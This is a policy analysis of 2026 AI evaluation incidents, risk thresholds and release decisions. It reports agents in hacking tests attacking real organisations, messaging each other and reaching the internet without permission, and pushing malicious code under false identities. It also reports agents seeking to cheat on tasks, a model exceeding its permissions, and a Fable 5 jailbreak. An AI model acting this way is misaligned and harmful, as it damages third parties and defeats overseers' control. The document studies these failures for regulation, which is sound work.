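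The more specific warnings came from OpenAI's daily operations. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and on 4 July agent activity caused an outage. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the messages were, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A regulator that received reports of minor incidents during training might have learned more from them than from the models' scores.

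OpenAI argues that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved its monitors using findings from the investigation, so this result does not show how well they would catch a different kind of incident.

METR's investigation was more independent, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Its team also had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than 1,000 very long transcripts. One of the investigators later published a personal post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If an investigator was surprised, existing test results had probably not led many specialists to expect such an attack.

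### Three organisations breached during tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left a connection open.

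The attacks needed only basic hacking skills, and Anthropic was already testing whether its models could find unknown software flaws, so the capability tests had not underestimated these models. The missing evidence was about propensity, meaning what a model would do if it encountered a real system during an exercise. Anthropic mentions no earlier test of this in its account.

The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and 15 real systems ran the malicious software it had published. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.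 Another reason for caution is that the review counted only runs in which a model broke into something, so it would have left out any run in which an older model noticed the danger and stopped in time.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate among runs with an open connection could be much higher. Anthropic does not report how many runs had one. If only 600 did, the rate among them was one in 100.

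### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access because real attackers have it. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a public software project to include malicious code. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

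| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol only about 2% of the time. But they were not independent, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. The five other models look safer, but even when pooled, their 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of nearly 7%.

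AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of live internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It had not told agents to leave real people alone, because models with alignment training had not clearly needed that instruction. It did not anticipate the extent and severity of what followed. This is the clearest evidence of the three that existing tests predicted this behaviour poorly, because a specialist evaluator with no product to defend had trusted the models enough to give them live internet access.

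### What the cases leave open

All three sets of incidents occurred within a few months, in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often released products would behave this way. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions.

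The record also depends on who looks for incidents and who publishes them. Anthropic searched its old transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was one of two outside testers to announce further incidents on the same day. A developer that never searches will have a clean record, so a comparison would wrongly favor it over one that does.

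Safeguards can also distort the incident record. Suppose one model scores high on a hacking test and would lead to 200 attacks a year without filters, while another scores low and would lead to 20. The developer gives only the first model filters, which stop 99% of attacks. The record then shows two attacks a year with the high-scoring model and 20 with the low-scoring one. The test correctly ranked the first model as more dangerous, but anyone who compared scores with incidents would conclude that the test was wrong.

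### Safety rules for the tests themselves

A regulator that requires more tests of this kind will also create more opportunities for harm. Drug companies limit the danger of their trials by starting with a small number of people, whereas OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its runs.

Faulty tasks seem to have increased the danger. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR says the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task that the benchmark's creators had included by mistake. In some of AISI's runs, incorrect instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model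 had trouble reaching its intended target and turned to real systems. Checking that every task has a solution therefore makes a test safer as well as more accurate.

All three organisations have since tightened their rules. AISI now requires a positive reason for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. Anthropic wants test environments, including those of outside suppliers, to meet the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. OpenAI requires monitoring of the written reasoning in tool-using tests of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After one of the most severe alerts, its staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Each organisation wrote these rules for itself after its own failure. A regulator could make them conditions for permission to test and send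 inspectors to check compliance.

Tighter rules for testing can weaken the evidence, because a model without internet access may fail at an attack that a criminal could complete using the same model online. A simulated internet, such as AISI later used with GPT-6 Astra, brings back the problem of evaluation awareness. A regulator would have to decide how much realism to give up and allow for that loss when interpreting a clean result.

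### Whether scores predict incidents

No published study appears to have compared the pre-release scores of a range of models with the misuse or incidents that followed. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) observes that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the real-world outcomes they are supposed to represent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

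The nearest thing to such a study concerns behaviour in ordinary chats. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers rerun users' past conversations on a new model, much as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks, to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. They tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, and checked the forecasts for GPT-5.4 against real use. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the paper reports that the method correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

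The forecasts were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. For the types of misbehavior whose rates changed a lot, the simulation was closer to the truth in 8 of 11 comparisons, and coin flips would do at least that well 11% of the time. The blog post *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports more mixed results across all types. It puts the typical error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7, and the largest errors at a factor of about 10. That accuracy would be useful for common faults but would offer little help with an attack that happens once in several million uses or depends on a situation absent from past conversations.

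Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the work because the conversations belong to OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explore whether public chat collections could be used instead. The original study calls for newer and more representative collections, with more examples of models using tools.

A proper study of dangerous capabilities could borrow its design from medicine. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains that researchers validate a surrogate by plotting the change in it against the change in the real outcome, with each trial as one point. Plausible surrogates can do badly on this check. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* reports that, across cancer trials, a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage is usually weakly or moderately linked to its effect on survival.

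For AI, each model would be one point, with its score on one axis and its incidents per million hours of use on the other. Researchers would need:

- scores from the same test, with equally strong elicitation for every model
- incidents that all developers must report under one definition, including those during testing
- the amount of use, and what kinds of people had access
- the safeguards in force, and the attempts they blocked

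Blocked attempts matter because they show danger that would otherwise go unseen when safeguards work. In the earlier example, counting attempts would rank the two models correctly, with 200 for the first and 20 for the second. Incident investigations could supply some of the other details. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active.

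Even with all this information, researchers would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between scores and incidents. In practice they would need more, because models from the same developer share training methods and are not independent. Few frontier models appear each year, and scores on a test may reach their ceiling before enough models have been tested.

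A regulator could begin sooner by requiring each developer to register, before release, a forecast of how often each kind of incident will occur, and then comparing the forecast with the incident reports. After several models, the regulator would know which developers' forecasts to trust and for which kinds of harm. This would work for incidents that are frequent enough to count. For a catastrophe there would be no reports to compare with the forecast, so the regulator would still need another way to estimate the risk from test scores.

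## Expert judgement and risk models as a source of thresholds

Aviation regulators set limits on disasters that are too rare to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a US rule that a failure which would prevent a safe landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. No manufacturer can check that limit by flying, because the rule of three would require 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure. Engineers instead break the disaster into smaller failures they can observe, and calculate how often these would coincide. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 flight-hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion flight-hours.

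*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large calculation of this kind in 1975. An AI regulator could try a similar calculation, using test scores in place of the part failure rates that engineers use.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

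The aviation limit is a risk threshold, a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, above which an activity is not accepted. Britain's nuclear regulator sets two, treating a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or a halt.

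A regulator needs a threshold to decide from a test result whether to approve a model. Claude Mythos Preview finished the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which by itself is no reason to approve or refuse the model. A capability rule might require extra safeguards for any model that finishes the attack at all, and this result would be enough to apply that rule. A risk rule might allow release only if the model adds less than a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. To apply the risk rule, a regulator would also need to know how many people would use the model to attack, how well their targets are defended, and how much damage the attacks would do.

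Capability thresholds are therefore easier to apply but harder to justify. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often omit conditions outside the model. If twice as many criminals take up hacking next year, a model becomes more dangerous even though its score stays the same.

### What developers have written down

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds in developers' safety policies as of January 2026. Developers revise these policies often, so some of the wording may have changed since then.

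Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". OpenAI's "High" level covered a model that could automate either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. Its "Critical" level included a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold was that a model could help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which is close to the language of risk but doesn't include a number.

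Meta's policy did more to connect its thresholds to tests. One outcome Meta wanted to prevent was the automated takeover of a company network protected by the best current security practices. The policy named the ability that would make this possible, which was reliably completing complex capture-the-flag challenges, a type of hacking puzzle, at a professional level. Testers can measure that ability, but the policy didn't specify a success rate for "reliably", so it is unclear whether a model that solves such puzzles in 3 of 10 attempts would qualify.

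A few developers have set numerical thresholds. Magic, a small AI company, set one at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. In a 2023 draft of its policy, OpenAI suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. That is the easiest of these thresholds to test, since an uplift trial could time people with and without the model. OpenAI later removed the threshold, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

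*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve policies would have scored 54%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

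The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises. The scorers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes quantitative risk management for AI, and based their criteria on a framework that some of them had helped write. Low marks for risk tolerance therefore partly reflect SaferAI's view of what a policy should contain. But anyone can read the policies to check the narrower finding that they set almost no numerical limits on harm.

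### Harm levels in law

Lawmakers have been more willing than developers to specify an amount of harm. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, near-term risk" of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses the same two figures in its definition of catastrophic risk.

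No evaluation measures either quantity. Hacking tests count completed tasks, and Anthropic's biology trial counted errors in a written protocol, but nobody has shown how many deaths would follow from a given score on either measure.

The $1 billion and 50-person figures also set only how severe the harm must be. The words "foreseeable" and "near-term" presumably exclude remote possibilities, but they don't specify whether the yearly chance must be 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000, which a nuclear regulator would consider very different risks.

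Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice agree to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced models using "state of the art" methods. The code leaves the choice of method to developers because it does not define these methods, and the workshop paper finds no consensus on what they are.

Vague thresholds can also weaken a law that depends on them. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had ignored a "significant" increase in risk if the company had never specified how large an increase was significant.

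### How a risk model works

A risk model is a calculation that links a test score to expected harm through a series of estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, covering attacks that range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

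Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps. They use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access to a network or moving through it. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that each later step succeeds given that the one before it did.

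They first fill in the risk model for attackers who have no useful AI, using crime data, case studies and an expert's review. Then they ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task and all easier ones. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For example, an expert might estimate how many groups would attack small businesses with ransomware each year if they had an AI model that could solve the hardest Cybench puzzle.

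For each factor, the experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two. They discuss their answers as a group and then estimate again, a procedure called a Delphi study. A computer repeatedly draws values from each expert's ranges and multiplies them to produce a range of possible damage.

The factors and the arrows between them form a Bayesian network. Each factor is a node with a probability for each of its possible values, and an arrow shows that one factor affects the probabilities of another. When new evidence changes one node, software recalculates the others.

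Jackson and colleagues sketch such a network for phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. They cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on automated, personalised messages. The rate was about the same for messages written by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a filter blocked every message the model detected, and 54% of recipients still clicked on the rest, only about 1.5% of messages would lead to a click (54% × 2.75%).

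A capability test would produce only the 54% figure. The network has nodes for the quality of the writing and for the email filter, so its estimate also depends on how many organisations have a good filter.

### A toy example

Every figure in this example is invented. Testers find that a model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test. A panel of experts then estimates how a model with that score would affect attacks on a power grid's control systems, where one successful attack would cost $2 billion.

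| Factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of entering the office network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then reaching the control system | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of then causing lasting damage | 10% | 10% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $120 million |

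The model adds $100 million a year in expected damage. If the regulator had set a limit of $200 million beforehand, the model would pass.

Suppose the test score is still 60%, but one expert expects the model to attract 200 groups instead of 20. Successful attacks rise to 0.6 a year and expected damage to $1.2 billion. The added damage is $1.18 billion, nearly six times the limit. Another expert, given the same score, agrees with the panel about the number of groups but puts the chance of lasting damage at 1%, with or without the model. The added damage is then only $10 million.

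Repeating the hacking test would not narrow this range, because the disagreement is about attackers and power grids. The regulator would learn more by finding out how many groups adopted earlier models, or by asking grid engineers how often an intruder in the control system could do lasting damage.

The result also depends on safeguards, because the example assumes that attackers can use the model freely. Murray and colleagues made the same assumption because determined attackers could still get round most developers' safeguards, but they suggest adding the chance of unrestricted access as a factor. If filters reduced that chance to one in ten, the added damage would fall from $100 million to $10 million.

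Expected damage also differs from the harm levels in the laws. A model that led to 120 thefts a year of $1 million each would have the same expected damage, $120 million a year, but no single theft would come near $1 billion. To apply a law about catastrophes, the regulator would use the rate of successful attacks, which is 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years.

### When experts supplied the numbers

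Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their Delphi study, and nine took part. The experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because it alone could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

They compared human experts with simulated ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After the model multiplied the estimates together, the increase in damage based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts'. The choice of who supplies the estimates can therefore change the result as much as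 the tenfold change in the toy example did.

The human experts also disagreed with each other, mostly about quantities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. So their estimates were least certain for models more capable than any they had seen, which are the models an approval regulator would have to judge. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate for every level of ability.

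In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it appeared to reduce expected damage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. Part of the apparent reduction, however, arose because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the rare, very large losses that raise an average.

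The largest estimated increase was in phishing. Neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people, so the scores can have contributed little to that estimate. The simulated experts relied mainly on general knowledge of what AI can do. In such a case, the calculation starts from a test score but hardly depends on it.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as finding the steps of an attack where AI helps most.

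### Whether the numbers help

Supporters of risk thresholds argue that developers already decide how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that considers its safeguards sufficient has implicitly accepted whatever risk remains. If the company published a limit, outsiders could dispute it and would notice if the company later relaxed it. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, argue that thresholds based on probabilities of harm are easier to test and defend. Murray and colleagues add that numbers show where experts disagree. In the toy example, a regulator could see that experts disagreed about how many groups would attack, and could look for evidence on that.

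The main objection is false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use it to compare different kinds of risk. An estimate of $100 million looks as reliable as a figure from accident records, even if it rests on nine people's guesses. Damage from cyberattacks probably has a "fat tail", meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find such events hard to estimate, so the estimated average could be badly wrong even if the experts judged ordinary attacks well.

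This objection is decisive against a rule that approves or refuses a model on its best estimate, but weaker against one that uses the whole range of estimates. A regulator could approve a model if even the highest credible estimate of added harm was below the limit, and refuse it if even the lowest was above. If the limit fell within the range, the regulator could allow a restricted use or ask for more evidence. This would apply to the model in the toy example, because its estimates run from $10 million to $1.18 billion and the limit is $200 million. With ranges this wide, it would apply to many other models too.

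A regulator could also use a risk model to choose a capability threshold before anyone tests a new AI model. The experts would estimate the added harm for scores of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The regulator would set the threshold at the highest score for which even the pessimistic estimate was acceptable. Testers would compare each new model's score with the threshold, and neither the developer nor the regulator could adjust the estimates to suit the result. This would meet the requirement of a threshold set beforehand, but the threshold would still be no more reliable than the estimates used to set it.

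No calculation can determine how much risk is intolerable. Jackson and colleagues call this a societal question. Most people who would suffer from an AI-enabled cyberattack on a hospital or power grid have no say in the model's release, and public opinion may take years to change safety standards.

### What remains unsettled

Researchers have not agreed on how to build these models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists several competing structures and notes that two groups that model the same danger differently may be unable to compare their results. Bayesian networks can become unmanageable because a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders improving their filters after a wave of attacks and attackers then changing their methods.

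Most current risk models also assume that errors in different estimates are unrelated. But an expert who overrates an AI model's skill will probably overrate it at every step. If an attack requires three steps and the expert's estimate for each is double the true probability, the estimated chance of a successful attack is eight times too high. Checking each pair of factors for such links quickly becomes laborious, because five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45.

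A more basic problem is turning evaluation results into probabilities in the first place, for which Jackson and colleagues found no standard method. They suggest checking a network against past incidents by giving it only the data available beforehand and seeing whether it predicts them. The workshop's experts warned that sources often report very different amounts of damage for the same kind of attack, which makes such a check hard to interpret.

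Even a well-tested risk model needs a baseline. Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a new AI model adds compared with some alternative. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. In the toy example, the new model adds $100 million a year in risk compared with a world without such AI. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model, the new one may add almost nothing.

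The competitor baseline is partly justified, since refusing the second model would prevent little harm while attackers can still use the first. But it lets total risk grow unnoticed. If each new model may add up to 20% to the risk left by its predecessor, ten releases can all pass and together multiply the risk by about six.

A fixed baseline would prevent this, but conditions without AI are becoming harder to measure. The workshop paper predicts that data on attacks made without AI will become scarce as attackers use it in less obvious ways, and the usual databases of software flaws do not record whether attackers used AI to exploit them. Estimates of what AI adds may then have to come from uplift trials, but keeping AI out of their control groups is also getting harder. Older crime statistics predate capable models, but Murray and colleagues caution that figures more than a year old may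 no longer describe how attackers behave.

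## Release decisions in 2026 and the evidence behind them

The United States had no approval regime for AI models in 2026, but officials and developers held back frontier models at least four times that year. The government made two of these decisions and OpenAI made the other two. They are the closest thing yet to a record of how test results influence release decisions.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

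On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it.

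The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

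On 26 June the Commerce Department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown began, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Lutnick said he issued the order because military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis odd. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but his order applied to nearly all foreigners, and he did not explain which military use the models made possible.

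Anthropic gave a different account of what had alarmed the government. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

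Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

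### A jailbreak and its missing comparison

The Amazon report showed that a bypass existed. To justify withdrawing Fable 5 while similar products stayed on sale, officials also needed to know whether the bypass let people do something they could not do with those products. Anthropic published such a comparison only after the order. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight in total, could write the same exploit code.

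If that is right, the reported demonstration gave no reason to treat Fable 5 differently. But a task that every model can do cannot show which one is most dangerous. It would be more worrying if the same technique also unlocked harder attacks that only a model of this class could carry out. Anthropic says it did not, and that the technique only got probably harmless requests, which the company blocks as a precaution, past the block. An outside tester could have checked this by trying the technique on hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and the weaker models cannot.

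Anthropic has an interest in its account being believed. It also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the public has only Anthropic's word for this. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments.

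The repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless coding work than before. The figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks variants. If 1% of attempts still got through and attempts were independent, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, which, if true, matters more than the percentage blocked.

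Lutnick withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In his letter, which Frenkel and Swanson of the New York Times saw, he credited Anthropic with taking steps to address the risks. He wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. None of these statements included an estimate of the diversion risk before or after the repair.

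The stated danger was use by foreign spies, but the reported evidence was a technique for making a model find software flaws, and the known fix was a filter against that technique. A drug regulator that withdrew a product over liver damage would want liver data before allowing it back. In this case, nobody outside the government can tell whether the evidence for ending the order addressed the risk of use by foreign spies.

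There was also no published threshold. On 18 June, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), a bipartisan group of four House members asked for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the order. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. A regulator working with the five requirements would have had answers to these questions before acting.

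Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new model, because no known safeguard resists every jailbreak. This is a good argument against such a rule, which would block safe and dangerous models alike, but it does not show that narrow jailbreaks are always tolerable. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so even a small gap in its safeguards could matter.

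Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Scoring the first criterion would have required the comparison that the June order lacked. To turn the scale into a rule, a regulator would still have to choose the score at which it would act.

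### GPT-5.6 and the vetted partners

During the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported for the broadcaster DW in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI complied, and the restricted rollout lasted two weeks. Because this was a request rather than an order, OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal.

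The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes drug-style approval for AI, complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release, but reaches much the same conclusion. She says nobody had defined when the review period began, what justified extending it, or what happened when it ended. About 100 organisations were on the access list, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

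Public test results would not have supplied the missing evidence. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Officials may have had better evidence in private, but people who don't know what it was can't learn from this case whether a test predicted anything.

### Two decisions by OpenAI

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September the company concluded that Astra had reached that level. Only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios'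 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI began the wider release two days later with a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Irwin (2026) notes in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Astra was much more capable than earlier models and harder to monitor. That makes it more difficult to check after release whether the restrictions work.

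OpenAI published its threshold well before it tested this model. But the threshold was stated in words rather than numbers, so another tester might disagree about how many well-defended systems a model must be able to break into to count as "Critical". OpenAI also wrote the rule, ran the tests, judged the result and can revise the policy.

OpenAI tightened controls in August because it could not rule out the danger, though it had not yet concluded that the danger was present. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to place the burden of proof on developers in this way. This was practical partly because OpenAI could sell a restricted version to the public and keep the full version for a few testers, rather than choose between full release and none.

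The fourth decision concerned Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This is the only one of the four decisions known to have depended on a propensity evaluation.

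OpenAI may have withheld the whole model this time because of the kind of failure involved. A developer can filter requests for help with hacking because they concern a recognisable subject. A model that exceeds its permissions may do so during any task, including office work, so no single filter removes the problem. Others could apply the same standard only if "reliably" were defined by a number and an agreed set of scenarios, since the rates in OpenAI's tests of Astra ranged from zero to 19% depending on the scenario.

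| Decision | Who decided | Evidence known to the public | Threshold published beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | Commerce Department | Amazon's jailbreak report, as Anthropic describes it | None | Both models back by 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 limited to vetted partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | No test result | None | Wider release after two weeks |
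| GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities limited | OpenAI | OpenAI's finding that the model was "Critical" | Yes, in words | Public version refuses advanced hacking requests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | OpenAI | Press reports of internal tests | None reported | October release dropped |

All four of these decisions restricted a model, and test results clearly contributed to three of them. The sample overrepresents restrictions, because a release that follows a clean test is routine and attracts little attention. Even so, the pattern fits the theory that test results can justify a veto more easily than an approval.

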